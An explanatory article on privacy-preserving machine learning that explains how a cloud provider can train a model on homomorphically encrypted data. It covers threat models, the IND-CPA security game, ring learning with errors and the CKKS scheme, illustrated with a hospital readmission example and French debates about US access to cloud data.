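# Encrypted Training and Trust in Cloud Providers: What Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Protects

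## What does encrypted training try to change about using a cloud provider?

Encrypted training lets a data owner train a machine-learning model on a cloud provider's computers without letting the provider read the data. The owner encrypts the data, keeps the key, and sends only the encrypted version. The provider trains on the encrypted data and produces an encrypted model, which only the keyholder can open. In 1978, cryptographers proposed the underlying idea of computing on data without decrypting it, and in 2019 a team mostly from IBM was the first to try it on the training of a neural network. Encrypted training is one form of privacy-preserving machine learning, a family of methods for training or running models while limiting what the parties involved learn about the data.

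Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within a month of going home. It has records of each patient's age, diagnoses, blood results, and whether they were readmitted, but it lacks the computers and perhaps also the expertise to build the model. A cloud provider can supply both. Ordinarily, the hospital uploads the records to rented machines, and from then on it has to care about who else can read the records.

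### Where ordinary encryption stops

Data is at rest when it is stored on a disk, in transit when it moves across a network, and in use while a processor works on it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report for the US standards agency NIST, describes the traditional cloud as encrypting data at rest and in transit, then decrypting it for processing. The data has to be decrypted because adding two blood-pressure readings under ordinary encryption gives a meaningless result. To compute an average, the processor needs the readings themselves, so the hospital's records stay readable in the provider's memory for as long as the training runs.

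During that time, a member of the provider's staff with administrative rights over the machine could read them, and so could an intruder who had stolen those rights. Bartock and colleagues worry in particular about "privileged infrastructure software", the programs that run underneath the customer's own and control the machine's memory. A court or a government agency can also order the provider to hand over whatever it can read.

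That last possibility has become a political issue in France. On 10 June 2025, a Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he said no. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he added that the situation had never occurred, and that Microsoft can refuse formally unfounded requests but must comply with valid ones.

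Eleven months later Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, gave a fuller defence, also under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records it. De Bilbao said that the CLOUD Act, the US law on demands for data that cloud companies hold, gives no bulk access, and that a judge has to find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a serious crime. She also said that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority and does not hand over its customers' encryption keys.

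The two testimonies are consistent. By the company's account, the risk has so far been theoretical, but it remains so because of American legal procedure and Microsoft's own conduct, and a French hospital controls neither. The remark about keys also needs qualifying. If a hospital alone holds the key to its files, it has little to fear from an order served on the provider while the files are only being stored. But training a model on them in the ordinary way requires readable copies on the provider's machines.

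In 2019 the French government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud for the Health Data Hub, a national platform for health data. The data protection authority later declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset, citing the reach of US law, according to PYMNTS. The journalist Leo Marchandon reported that in April 2026 the contract for records covering tens of millions of people went to another company, Scaleway. The change addresses the complaint about US law, but the records now depend on Scaleway's staff and defences instead of Microsoft's. Encrypted training aims to keep readable data off the machine, whoever runs it. An order served on the provider would then yield scrambled data, and anyone who wanted the records would have to go to the hospital.

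### What training does with the records

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a patient's record as a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the patient will return. A neural network does this in layers, and each layer passes its sums through a curved function, called the activation function. Without activation functions, the layers together would compute only a single weighted sum.

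Training sets the weights. They usually start out random. The computer runs a record through the model and compares the output with what really happened, using a formula called the loss. A common choice is half the squared difference: if the model gives 0.3 for a patient who did come back (which counts as 1), the loss is (0.3 − 1)² / 2, or 0.245. The computer then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. This is the gradient. A gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

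new weight = old weight − α × (gradient of the loss for that weight)

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. In practice the computer averages the gradient over a small group of records, a mini-batch, takes a step, and goes on to the next group, often passing through the whole dataset dozens of times.

Few organisations now train a model from random weights if they can avoid it. Pretraining is the long, expensive first phase, usually on a huge body of general data. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model for a much shorter time on data for a particular purpose. Our hospital would probably want to fine-tune.

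The outputs, losses and gradients depend on the patients' data, as do the weights after the first training step. Encrypting the records would be no use if the gradients were left readable. Everything that training derives from the records has to stay encrypted too, which is a large part of why the technique is hard.

### Keys and gloveboxes

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. Public-key encryption uses a public key, which anyone may have and which can only encrypt, and a secret key, which decrypts and stays with its owner. Cryptographers have a strict standard for "unreadable", which is roughly that an attacker who knows a ciphertext holds one of two messages should be unable to tell which.

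Homomorphic encryption adds one more operation, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry calls Evaluate in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*. Evaluate takes ciphertexts and a description of a function, and returns a ciphertext of the function's result without using the secret key. Gentry compares this to a jeweller, Alice, who does not trust her workers. She locks gold and diamonds in a transparent box with gloves built into its side, so the workers can assemble a ring but cannot take anything out. Only Alice has the key. Gentry points out that the comparison is inexact, because the workers can see the diamonds, whereas someone handling ciphertexts cannot see what is in them.

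Gentry also requires the server to return a short answer that takes no more computation to decrypt than a fresh ciphertext, however long the server's computation was. Without this requirement, a scheme could meet the definition even if the server just sent back all the ciphertexts with a note of what to compute, leaving the owner to decrypt them and do the work.

In the hospital's case, the hospital is the client, which holds the data, encrypts it, and keeps the secret key. The provider's machine is the server. The patients are the data subjects, the people the data is about. The recipient is whoever gets the decrypted model, which here is also the hospital. The patients take no part in the protocol and hold no key, and the hospital can still read their records throughout.

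### From a loan company to neural networks

The idea is older than the cloud. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978), in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, imagined a small loan company that stores its records on a commercial time-sharing computer, a large machine that many firms rented by the hour. The company distrusts the service's systems programmers, who could presumably read everything. Yet it wants answers to questions such as the size of its average outstanding loan. The paper gives it four options:

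- buy its own computer;
- use the service for storage only, and fetch the data back for every calculation;
- persuade the service to modify its hardware, so that readable data exists only for brief moments inside the processor;
- encrypt the data in such a way that the computer can work on it as it is.

These are still more or less the options a hospital has. Cloud providers now sell the third as a product, and the fourth is homomorphic encryption.

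One of the paper's sample schemes shows how a computer can multiply encrypted numbers. The company picks a secret number, such as 17, and writes its figures in base 17. Then 21 becomes (1, 4), because 21 = 1 × 17 + 4, and 44 becomes (2, 10). Without knowing the base, the computer multiplies the pairs as if they were polynomials, never carrying, and gets (2, 18, 40). The company decodes this as 2 × 289 + 18 × 17 + 40 = 924, which is 21 × 44. But anyone who learns that (2, 10) stands for 44 can find the base by solving 2n + 10 = 44. Rivest admitted in the discussion printed with the paper that none of the examples was very satisfactory. In their 1987 paper *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, Brickell and Yacobi broke the four additive schemes among these examples, two of them from the ciphertexts alone.

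Rivest and colleagues also found that an encryption scheme can't keep values hidden if the computer can both encrypt numbers of its own choosing and see whether one hidden value is larger than another. The computer can then find any hidden value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and about twenty comparisons are enough for a loan of up to a million dollars. This is a problem for the loan company, which wanted to know how many loans exceeded $5,000. Later schemes avoid it by keeping the result of each comparison encrypted, so the server computes the result without learning it. However, this means the server can never look at an intermediate result to decide what to do next.

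For thirty years, nobody had a workable scheme for running arbitrary computations on encrypted data. Basic RSA, the well-known public-key system, allows multiplication of ciphertexts, and other schemes allowed addition, but training needs long sequences of both. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (Gentry, 2009) gave the first construction that handles any computation. Each of its ciphertexts carries a small error that grows with every operation, fastest with multiplication, until decryption fails. To prevent this, the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a ciphertext of the same value with a smaller error, so the computation can continue. This step, called bootstrapping, requires a lot of computation.

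### Predicting on encrypted data and training on it

Researchers worked on prediction first. In *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014), almost the same hospital wants a cloud service to predict a patient's risk of readmission, but regulations forbid it to reveal the patient's file. The provider already has a model trained on unencrypted data. The hospital encrypts one patient's record, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the answer. The paper proves that this can work but reports no experiments. A working system, also called CryptoNets, followed two years later. According to *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (2018), it recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and took 205 seconds for a prediction. It could still make about 59,000 predictions an hour because each ciphertext held values from many images.

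In encrypted prediction, the provider owns the weights and can read them, each record passes through the model once, and the server returns a single number. In encrypted training, the weights depend on the encrypted data, so they become ciphertexts too, and the server cannot read the model it is building. Training also requires much deeper arithmetic. Homomorphic schemes offer only addition and multiplication, so Xie and colleagues replace each activation function with a polynomial. If each layer has degree d, a network of l layers has degree d to the power l, so five layers that each square their input give degree 32. Each gradient step raises the degree further. Xie and colleagues concluded that learning from encrypted data was feasible only for small datasets or simple models, though a few steps of fine-tuning on a model already trained on unencrypted data might be practical, and the field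 did later move in that direction.

Researchers had trained simpler models, such as linear regressions, on encrypted data before anyone tried a neural network. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data* (2019), Nandakumar, Ratha and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to train one non-interactively, meaning that the client does not have to help during the computation. The client encrypts the examples and their labels and sends them to the provider, which chooses the network's design. After training, the provider either returns the encrypted weights or keeps them and answers encrypted queries. The test network had only 2,778 weights and read digits shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

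Nandakumar and colleagues demonstrated less than the 96% accuracy in their abstract suggests. They ran a single mini-batch of 60 images under encryption and confirmed that the gradient computations matched the unencrypted ones exactly. The 96% comes from training the same network, with the same rounded numbers, on unencrypted data. Because the arithmetic is identical, it is fair to infer that encrypted training would reach the same accuracy, but they did not train a network from start to finish under encryption, which they estimated to be four or five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training.

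Most research on encrypted machine learning still focuses on prediction. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight encrypted systems for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Six do only prediction, and the other two, including FELID, do fine-tuning. In FELID, the server hosts a language model, and the client holds the private data and the secret key. The client turns its text into lists of numbers on its own machine and encrypts them. The server computes the loss and the weight updates under encryption, and later returns encrypted predictions for the client to decrypt.

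### Two kinds of user

Articles about this technology often promise to protect "the user", and the word covers two quite different situations.

In one of them, the user is a client like the hospital, which wants its own model and hires a cloud provider to train it. Encrypted training was designed for this case. The client holds the key and receives the model, and the provider needs to see neither.

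In the other case, the user types questions into a chatbot or uploads photographs to a service, and the company behind it wants to train its next model on that data. The protection depends on who holds the key. If the user holds it, the company ends up with a model it cannot read. Nandakumar and colleagues note that a model trained with their own system is useful only to those with the key. If the company holds the key, the encryption hides nothing from the company. Xie and colleagues mention a variant in which many people encrypt under separate keys and must all take part in decrypting the result. This would give each person a veto, but it is hard to imagine millions of customers using it.

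At present, such a person mostly has a promise to rely on, and sometimes not even that. De Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft commits by contract not to use its business and public-sector customers' data for advertising or mine it for commercial purposes. That commitment would cover a hospital, but a patient who looks up a diagnosis at home on a private account would have to rely on other terms.

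## What does the scheme promise, and against whom?

Cryptographers write down a threat model before they call a system secure: who takes part, what the attacker can see and do, and what has to stay hidden. Most work on encrypted training uses the same threat model, in which one client holds the data and the secret key, and one server, treated as the attacker, does the training.

The server in this model is honest-but-curious, or "semi-honest". *HETAL* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the cryptographer Oded Goldreich's definition, in which such a participant follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn everything it can from the messages it legitimately receives. An administrator who runs the hospital's training job as ordered but also reads the files fits this description. A malicious server may do anything, including skipping steps or swapping one ciphertext for another.

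Papers often exclude malicious servers from their threat models without giving a reason. *HE-DAP* (2026), which describes a system for computing statistics on encrypted data, gives the reason that a provider would not tamper with the computation because doing so would damage its trustworthiness and its business. This is probably true of large cloud companies most of the time. But it is an argument from reputation, much like Microsoft France's appeal to its own record, and encrypted training is meant to reduce the need to rely on a provider's reputation.

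### What passes between client and server

Lee and colleagues spell out the whole exchange for a client that has data but does not know how to train a model:

1. The client runs its records through a public pretrained model on its own machine. This turns each record into a list of numbers, called features.
2. The client encrypts the features and the labels (for the hospital, whether each patient came back) and sends them to the server. It also sends the encrypted features of some records it has set aside for testing, but keeps their labels.
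3. The server trains a final layer on the ciphertexts. After each pass through the data, it sends back encrypted predictions for the test records. The client decrypts them, works out the loss, and tells the server to stop once the loss has stopped falling.
4. The server returns the best version of the encrypted layer, and the client decrypts it.

The server also needs some keys. *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* (Albrecht, Chase and colleagues, 2018) includes an evaluation key for whoever computes on the ciphertexts, in addition to the public and secret keys. In practice, the evaluation key has several parts, one for multiplying ciphertexts and others for shifting the numbers packed inside a ciphertext or bootstrapping the ciphertext.

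The last ingredient is the program, which the provider usually supplies. Lee and colleagues count this as a benefit to the provider, whose settings and training know-how never reach the client.

Designs differ in what the client receives. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adapts a language model by LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The server keeps the original weights unencrypted and the added matrices encrypted. The client receives only encrypted answers to its queries, never the matrices.

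### A guessing game

Section 1 gave only a rough version of the standard that an encryption scheme has to meet. The exact version is a game called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. Gentry (2022), in *Homomorphic encryption*, sets it out between a challenger and an adversary:

1. The challenger generates the keys, gives the adversary the public ones, and secretly tosses a coin to get b, which is 0 or 1.
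2. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger encrypts m_b and hands over the ciphertext. They can repeat this many times with new pairs, but b stays the same.
3. The adversary guesses b.

The score is the adversary's advantage:

advantage = | Pr[the guess is correct] − 1/2 |

An adversary that always guesses 0 has an advantage of zero, and one that is right three times in four has an advantage of 0.25. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if every adversary that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it falls faster than 1/λ^c for every constant c as the security parameter λ (roughly, the strength setting of the keys) increases.

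Gentry points out that a real attacker may be able to influence what gets encrypted, so it is reasonable to let the adversary choose the messages. For example, someone who goes to the hospital's emergency department already knows one record in the next upload.

The game also rules out any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. The adversary could submit the pair (m, m) to learn the ciphertext of m, then submit m with a different message and check whether that ciphertext comes back. For the hospital, such a scheme would turn the column of readmissions into two ciphertexts repeated thousands of times, and the provider could count how often each appears. Secure schemes therefore use fresh randomness in every encryption.

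Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who devised the game in 1982, also proved that it captures the broader promise that whatever someone can work out about a message from its ciphertext, they could have worked out without it.

### Why training gives the server nothing extra

The security game covers only the encryption of messages, but training produces millions of further ciphertexts for the outputs, gradients, and each new set of weights. There is a short argument that producing them leaks nothing.

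Suppose the provider has a method, S, that looks at everything on the server during training and tells dataset A from dataset B more often than chance. The two datasets have the same number of records and fields. An adversary in the game could then use S to win:

1. It submits the records of A and B as pairs, and receives encryptions of one dataset or the other.
2. It now holds exactly what the server holds at the start, namely the ciphertexts, the public key and the evaluation keys.
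3. It runs the training program itself. No step of the program uses the secret key, so it obtains every encrypted gradient and weight that the server would have seen.
4. It gives all of this to S and repeats S's answer.

The adversary is right exactly as often as S is, so they have the same advantage. If the encryption is IND-CPA secure, that advantage is negligible, so S cannot exist. This is what Rho and colleagues mean when they base their entire security model on the security of CKKS, the homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers that most current systems use.

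A malicious server that runs the wrong program still learns nothing from the ciphertexts alone, because the privacy argument does not depend on which program the server runs. However, it can return a wrong model or try to learn from how the client reacts to one. A later section covers both attacks.

The argument depends on the client never sending back anything it computed with the secret key, because the adversary in the game sees no decryptions. The stop signal in *HETAL* breaks this condition. Lee and colleagues argue that the signal does not seem useful for recovering the data. That judgement is not part of the proof, but it is reasonable if the server is honest. If training can last at most 100 passes, the stopping point has at most 100 possible values and reveals less than seven bits of information about the whole dataset.

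Sharing decrypted results with third parties can leak the secret key. Zama, a French company that makes homomorphic encryption software, therefore assumes in its documentation that the key's owner does not share them.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof shows that reading the data during training is as hard as breaking the encryption. The encryption's security depends on assumptions, mainly that a problem called ring learning with errors is hard to solve.

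A toy version uses ordinary numbers. Take a secret s = 12 and do all arithmetic modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. Pick a random number a = 31 and multiply it by the secret to get 372, which is 81 modulo 97. Then add a small random error, say 2, and publish the pair (31, 83). Without the error, one pair would be enough to find s. The attacker's challenge is to tell many such pairs from pairs of completely random numbers. In the toy version, the attacker can try all 97 secrets. The ring version replaces each number with a polynomial that has thousands of coefficients, and nobody knows a feasible attack.

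In simplified form, a ciphertext is such a pair with the message added to its second part. If the second part looks random, it still looks random with a message added, so it gives the adversary in the game no usable information about the message. The keyholder can subtract a × s, which leaves the message plus a small error.

Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues note in *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* that ring learning with errors is provably at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. But nobody has proved that those lattice problems are hard. Gentry points out that we do not even know whether the kind of hardness public-key encryption relies on exists. Cryptographers trust problems that have resisted attack for a long time, but these sometimes turn out to be easier than expected. In 1990 a new algorithm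 made factoring large numbers considerably faster, and in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor them efficiently.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's AI model Mythos found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme under consideration as a US standard. The attack does not carry over to encrypted training, which relies on a different lattice problem. Still, a provider can keep ciphertexts indefinitely, and a diagnosis can remain sensitive for the rest of a patient's life, so the problem behind encrypted training has to stay hard for that long.

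The second assumption concerns the evaluation keys, which contain encrypted information about the secret key. In one scheme that Albrecht and colleagues describe, the multiplication key encrypts the square of the secret key under the secret key itself. Bootstrapping needs an encryption of the whole secret key. The basic security game doesn't give the adversary such encryptions, so the proof needs a stronger assumption, called circular security, that the scheme stays secure even when an encryption of its own secret key is public.

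Gentry admits that researchers do not understand circular security very well. They can construct schemes that are secure in the ordinary game but break completely once the secret key is published encrypted under its own public key, although these examples are contrived. Generating a chain of keys and encrypting each secret key under the next public key makes the proof work without assuming circular security, but the client has to fix the length of the computation in advance and supply a new key for every link. This is unattractive for training, which needs many bootstrapping steps, and Nandakumar and colleagues assumed circular security in their 2019 experiment.

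Finally, the parameters must make the problem hard enough. Security of 128 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Zhang and colleagues aim for this level, with polynomials of 65,536 coefficients. Nandakumar and colleagues settled for about 80 bits, which reduces the work of an attack by a factor of about 280 trillion.

These figures can go out of date. Bossuat and colleagues consider the tables in the standard by Albrecht and colleagues somewhat outdated because attacks have improved. Those tables also cover only polynomials with at most 32,768 coefficients. Zhang and colleagues cite the standard for their 128 bits of security, but their polynomials are twice that long, so the tables alone do not establish the figure, which may well be right. Many implementations also use sparse secret keys, which are mostly zeros, because they reduce the computation needed for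 bootstrapping, but several known attacks exploit the zeros. Bossuat and colleagues left sparse keys out of their tables because their estimating tool could not yet work out how much computation those attacks require.

### What the provider can still see

Even if every assumption holds, the provider learns a lot about the job. *BEDCrypt* (2026), a system for querying encrypted genome data, gives an unusually explicit list of what the server sees: the encryption parameters, the public keys, the ciphertexts, and which stored blocks each query touches. The client secretly shuffles the blocks beforehand so that their positions do not reveal which region of the genome they come from.

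*HE-DAP* is less strict about metadata. It treats how many values a ciphertext can hold, and how many more multiplications it can support, as harmless because neither depends on the data. This is correct for those two quantities but not for the number of ciphertexts, which depends on how much data the client has.

How much the number of ciphertexts reveals depends on the packing. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) encrypts each record separately, so the server can count the records exactly. Zhang and colleagues pack 32,768 numbers into each ciphertext. At that size, a hospital with 50,000 records of 40 fields each would send 62 full or partly full ciphertexts, and the provider would know only that they held at most about two million numbers. A hospital that uploads new records every night also shows the provider how busy it has been.

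The provider knows the model's architecture, usually because it chose it. Even if it hadn't, it could infer a good deal about it from the keys. In *ReBoot*, the server needs a separate key for each distance by which it shifts numbers inside a ciphertext, and those distances depend on the layer widths, rounded up to a power of two.

The provider also knows how many training steps it ran and how long they took. The running time, at least, reveals nothing about individual patients, because the server cannot act on intermediate values and so does the same work whatever the blood results are.

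The provider knows who the client is, since the client has an account and pays a bill. This hardly matters for a large hospital training a readmission model, but the existence of the job may be sensitive for a small addiction clinic or a person training a model on their own diary.

### Attacks on the client, and a provider that walks away

The proof makes all the secrecy depend on one key, so anyone who steals that key and can get the ciphertexts can read everything, including data uploaded years before. An intruder on the hospital's own computers does not need the key, because the records are readable there before encryption.

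The client's software is a subtler problem. Lee and colleagues observe that a service for non-experts would probably supply the program that encrypts the data, so the data would be safe only if that program were trustworthy. The scheme is supposed to keep the provider from reading the records, yet the provider would write the code that handles them before encryption. Lee and colleagues suggest publishing the source for third parties to inspect, and the provider would lose little by doing so, since the program consists of a known pretrained model and an encryption function. The hospital would still have to make sure that it runs the same program the inspectors read.

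The keyholder can also leak information unintentionally. According to Gentry, the time it takes to decrypt a message can reveal something about the key. Bossuat and colleagues mention earlier work that exploited such side channels in some homomorphic encryption software.

Encryption doesn't make the provider do its job, either. The provider can still raise its prices, lose the data or close the account. In *HETAL*, the client at least ends up with its own model. In Rho and colleagues' design, the fine-tuned weights never leave the server, so a hospital that loses access to its provider also loses the model.

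### Who the scheme covers

The basic scheme here means one client that keeps its key safe and sends back nothing it has decrypted.

| Adversary | What they can get hold of | Does the basic scheme keep the records from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Curious employee of the provider | Ciphertexts, public and evaluation keys, program, metadata | Yes |
| Intruder in the provider's systems | The same | Yes, but not from an intruder in the client's systems |
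| Government with an order to the provider | Whatever the provider holds | Yes, but the client may receive an order of its own |
| Cheating provider | The same, plus control of the computation and perhaps the client's software | Partly: the ciphertexts reveal nothing, but the model may be wrong and the software may leak |
| Recipient of the trained model | The decrypted model | No |
| Other contributors of data | Often the secret key or a share of it | No, without further arrangements |

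The scheme does not protect the training data from people who receive the decrypted model. In *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat the server and the model's users as separate threats. They use encryption to protect against the server. To protect against users, they add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the result.

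When several hospitals pool their records, each must also consider whether it can trust the others. In *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), all the clients share one secret key, which a leader generates and distributes, while the server gets only the public and evaluation keys. The design assumes that no client colludes with the server, on the grounds that regulated organisations have little incentive to misbehave. If a client did collude, the provider could read every client's contributions.

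The alternative is to split the key so that, say, any three of five hospitals must cooperate to decrypt. *HE-OFT* (2026) shows that when the server asks a hospital to help decrypt a ciphertext, the hospital cannot tell from the ciphertext whether it encrypts the agreed result or another hospital's raw records. If the hospital could, it could also tell two encrypted messages apart, and the scheme would not be IND-CPA secure.

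## How can a server train a model on data it cannot read?

The server trains on ciphertexts using CKKS, an encryption scheme that supports only addition, multiplication, and rotation, which shifts the numbers inside a ciphertext. The training program has to build everything from these three operations, including functions that have no exact formula in sums and products. Cheon, Kim and colleagues, whose initials give the scheme its name, published it in 2016 in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*.

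### Turning numbers into a polynomial

Suppose the hospital's record for one patient is x = (1, 2), two measurements already scaled to a convenient size. The security of CKKS rests on a hard problem called ring learning with errors, which uses polynomials with whole-number coefficients. So the hospital has to turn (1, 2) into such a polynomial before encrypting it.

*ckks polynomials the canonical embedding and encoding* (Kun, 2026) explains the method in detail. The client picks a size N, a power of two, and finds a polynomial with N real coefficients whose values at certain fixed points are the numbers it wants to store. These points are the N complex solutions of xᴺ + 1 = 0, which come in mirror-image pairs. Because the coefficients are real, the polynomial takes mirror-image values at the two points of a pair, so it can store only N/2 numbers.

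With N = 4, the polynomial 1.5 − 0.354x + 0.354x³ equals 1 at the first point and 2 at the second. Its coefficients are not whole numbers, so the client multiplies them by a scaling factor Δ and rounds. With Δ = 100 it gets

150 − 35x + 35x³

To decode this, the client evaluates it at the two points and divides by 100, getting 1.005 and 1.995. The rounding error shrinks as Δ grows, and Kun describes 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, as a typical value for Δ.

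With this encoding, polynomial arithmetic acts on all the stored numbers at once. If one polynomial equals 2 at some point and another equals 3 there, their sum equals 5 at that point and their product equals 6. Multiplying also produces powers of x above the third, which the server removes by replacing x⁴ with −1. This changes none of the stored numbers, because x⁴ equals −1 at each of the points. Each position for a number is called a slot, and with N = 65,536 a single multiplication multiplies 32,768 pairs of numbers.

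### Ciphertexts and noise

A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials. In the compact form given in *CKKS Intro*, with m for the encoded message and s for the secret key:

Encrypt(m) = (a, b), where b = a·s + e + m (mod q)

Decrypt(a, b) = b − a·s = m + e (mod q)

Here a is a random polynomial, chosen anew for each ciphertext, and e is a small random error. The modulus q is a large whole number, and the client and server keep only each coefficient's remainder after division by q.

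Encrypting in this form requires the secret key s, but a public key lets anyone encrypt. The public key is a pair (a₀, b₀) with b₀ = a₀·s + e₀, which is an encryption of zero. To encrypt a message m, the sender multiplies both parts of the pair by a small random polynomial v, then adds the message and two new errors, e₁ and e₂, to get (v·a₀ + e₁, v·b₀ + e₂ + m). Decrypting this with the same formula leaves m + v·e₀ + e₂ − e₁·s, which is the message plus a small error.

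Earlier schemes kept the message and the error apart so that the keyholder could remove the error completely. Cheon and colleagues let the two mix, so the decrypted result is never exactly the message m. They treat the error as one more rounding error, reasoning that most real measurements are approximate anyway.

The toy cipher from section 2, with s = 12 and q = 97, shows the arithmetic with plain numbers instead of polynomials. Let Δ = 10, so the value 1 becomes 10. With a = 31 and e = 2, the product a·s is 81 modulo 97, and the ciphertext is (31, 93). Decrypting gives 93 − 81 = 12, or 1.2 after dividing by Δ. Similarly, (50, 37) holds the value 2 with an error of −1 and decrypts to 1.9.

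To add the values, the server adds the pairs and gets (81, 33), which decrypts to 31, or 3.1. The errors add up along with the messages.

### Multiplication and levels

Multiplying the two values should give 12 × 19 = 228, which represents 2.28 because the product is scaled by Δ² = 100. But 228 is larger than the modulus, 97, so the result wraps around to 34.

So the client has to start with a larger modulus, such as 9,700 (97 × 10 × 10), which can hold 228. The server then divides the ciphertext by 10 and rounds, which leaves about 23 at the original scale of 10, with a modulus of 970. Cheon and colleagues call this step rescaling. A second multiplication and rescaling reduce the modulus to 97, which is too small for a third multiplication.

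A ciphertext's level is the number of times it can still be rescaled. A ciphertext with modulus pᴸ × q₀ has L levels, where p is about the size of Δ. Addition uses no levels, but multiplying by a known constant uses one because the constant also has to carry a scale.

Rescaling keeps the modulus to about 240 bits when the server squares a number five times, whereas a 40-bit scale would otherwise grow to 1,280 bits. Rescaling also shrinks the error along with the message, and Cheon and colleagues prove that the final result is at most one bit less precise than with ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

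The server multiplies messages it cannot see by expanding the brackets:

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The server can compute b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂ from the two ciphertexts. Together these encrypt the product, but decrypting them requires s² as well as s, and every further multiplication would add higher powers. To avoid this, the server uses the multiplication key from section 2, which is s² times a large constant P, encrypted under s. It multiplies that key by a₁a₂ and divides by P. The result is an ordinary pair that decrypts to a₁a₂s² plus a small error, and the server adds it to the other two parts.

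### Rotation

Each slot interacts only with the same slot in another ciphertext, but training requires sums across slots, which rotation makes possible. If the server replaces x by x³ in 150 − 35x + 35x³, it gets 150 + 35x − 35x³, because x⁹ equals x when x⁴ = −1. The new polynomial decodes to (1.995, 1.005), the same two numbers in the opposite order.

The server makes this replacement in both parts of the ciphertext, a and b. The result decrypts under a secret key altered in the same way, so the server uses a rotation key to convert it back to the original key. Rotation uses no levels, but it is slow. Crockett (2022), in *A Low-Depth Homomorphic Circuit for Logistic Regression Model Training*, calls it the most computationally intense of the basic operations.

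To add the two numbers in (0.1, 0.4), the server rotates the ciphertext to get (0.4, 0.1) and adds the two versions, which puts 0.5 in both slots. With 1,024 numbers, it does this ten times, halving the rotation distance each time.

### One training step

Logistic regression is about the simplest model that can predict readmission. Its one layer computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to z to get a probability p.

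Let the weights be w = (0.1, 0.2) and the learning rate α = 0.1. The patient with x = (1, 2) did come back, so the label y is 1. Then z = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 and p = 0.6225. The usual loss for this model is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened. Its gradient is (p − y)·x, so the step is

new w = w + α(y − p)x

The sigmoid is not a polynomial, so the server uses the first terms of its Taylor series instead:

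σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48

At z = 0.5 this gives 0.6224, an error of less than 0.0001. The encrypted step then goes as follows.

| Level used | What the server computes | Value inside the ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| First | x times w, then a rotation and an addition | (0.1, 0.4), then z = 0.5 |
| Second | z², z/4 and z/48 | 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0104 |
| Third | z² times z/48, then the additions that give p | 0.0026, then p = 0.6224 |
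| Fourth | (y − p) times αx | 0.3776 × (0.1, 0.2) = (0.0378, 0.0755) |

Finally, the server adds the last result to w, which uses no level, and gets an encryption of about (0.138, 0.276). The label y is also encrypted, so the server doesn't know which way it has moved the weights.

The step takes four levels only because the learning rate is already part of αx. Multiplying by α at the end would take a fifth. The client can encrypt αx alongside x, or the server can compute it during the first level, since α is public and x is already available. (In this example αx happens to equal w.)

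In practice a ciphertext holds a whole mini-batch, with one record in each row of a grid. Adding along the rows leaves partial sums from neighbouring rows in some slots. The server removes them by multiplying by a mask of ones and zeros, which uses another level. Crockett starts from an earlier design that needs five levels per step. That count includes the mask and momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's movement so that training takes fewer steps.

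Crockett brings this down to an average of 2.5, mainly by substituting the formula for the new weights into the formula for the next z, so that the server can compute both at the same time. The server does more multiplications overall, but fewer of them depend on each other, and only a chain of dependent multiplications uses up levels.

### Bootstrapping

The features come from fresh ciphertexts, but the weights lose levels with each step. If the weights start with eight levels, they have four left after one of the steps above and none after two, so the server must bootstrap them before it can take a third step.

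A ciphertext with no levels left has the smallest modulus, q₀. The server first treats the same a and b as if they belonged to a much larger modulus. This restores the levels, but b − a·s no longer wraps around at q₀, so the ciphertext now encrypts m + e + q₀·I, where I is a polynomial with small whole-number coefficients that nobody knows. The server has to remove the multiples of q₀ by taking a remainder, which is not a polynomial function.

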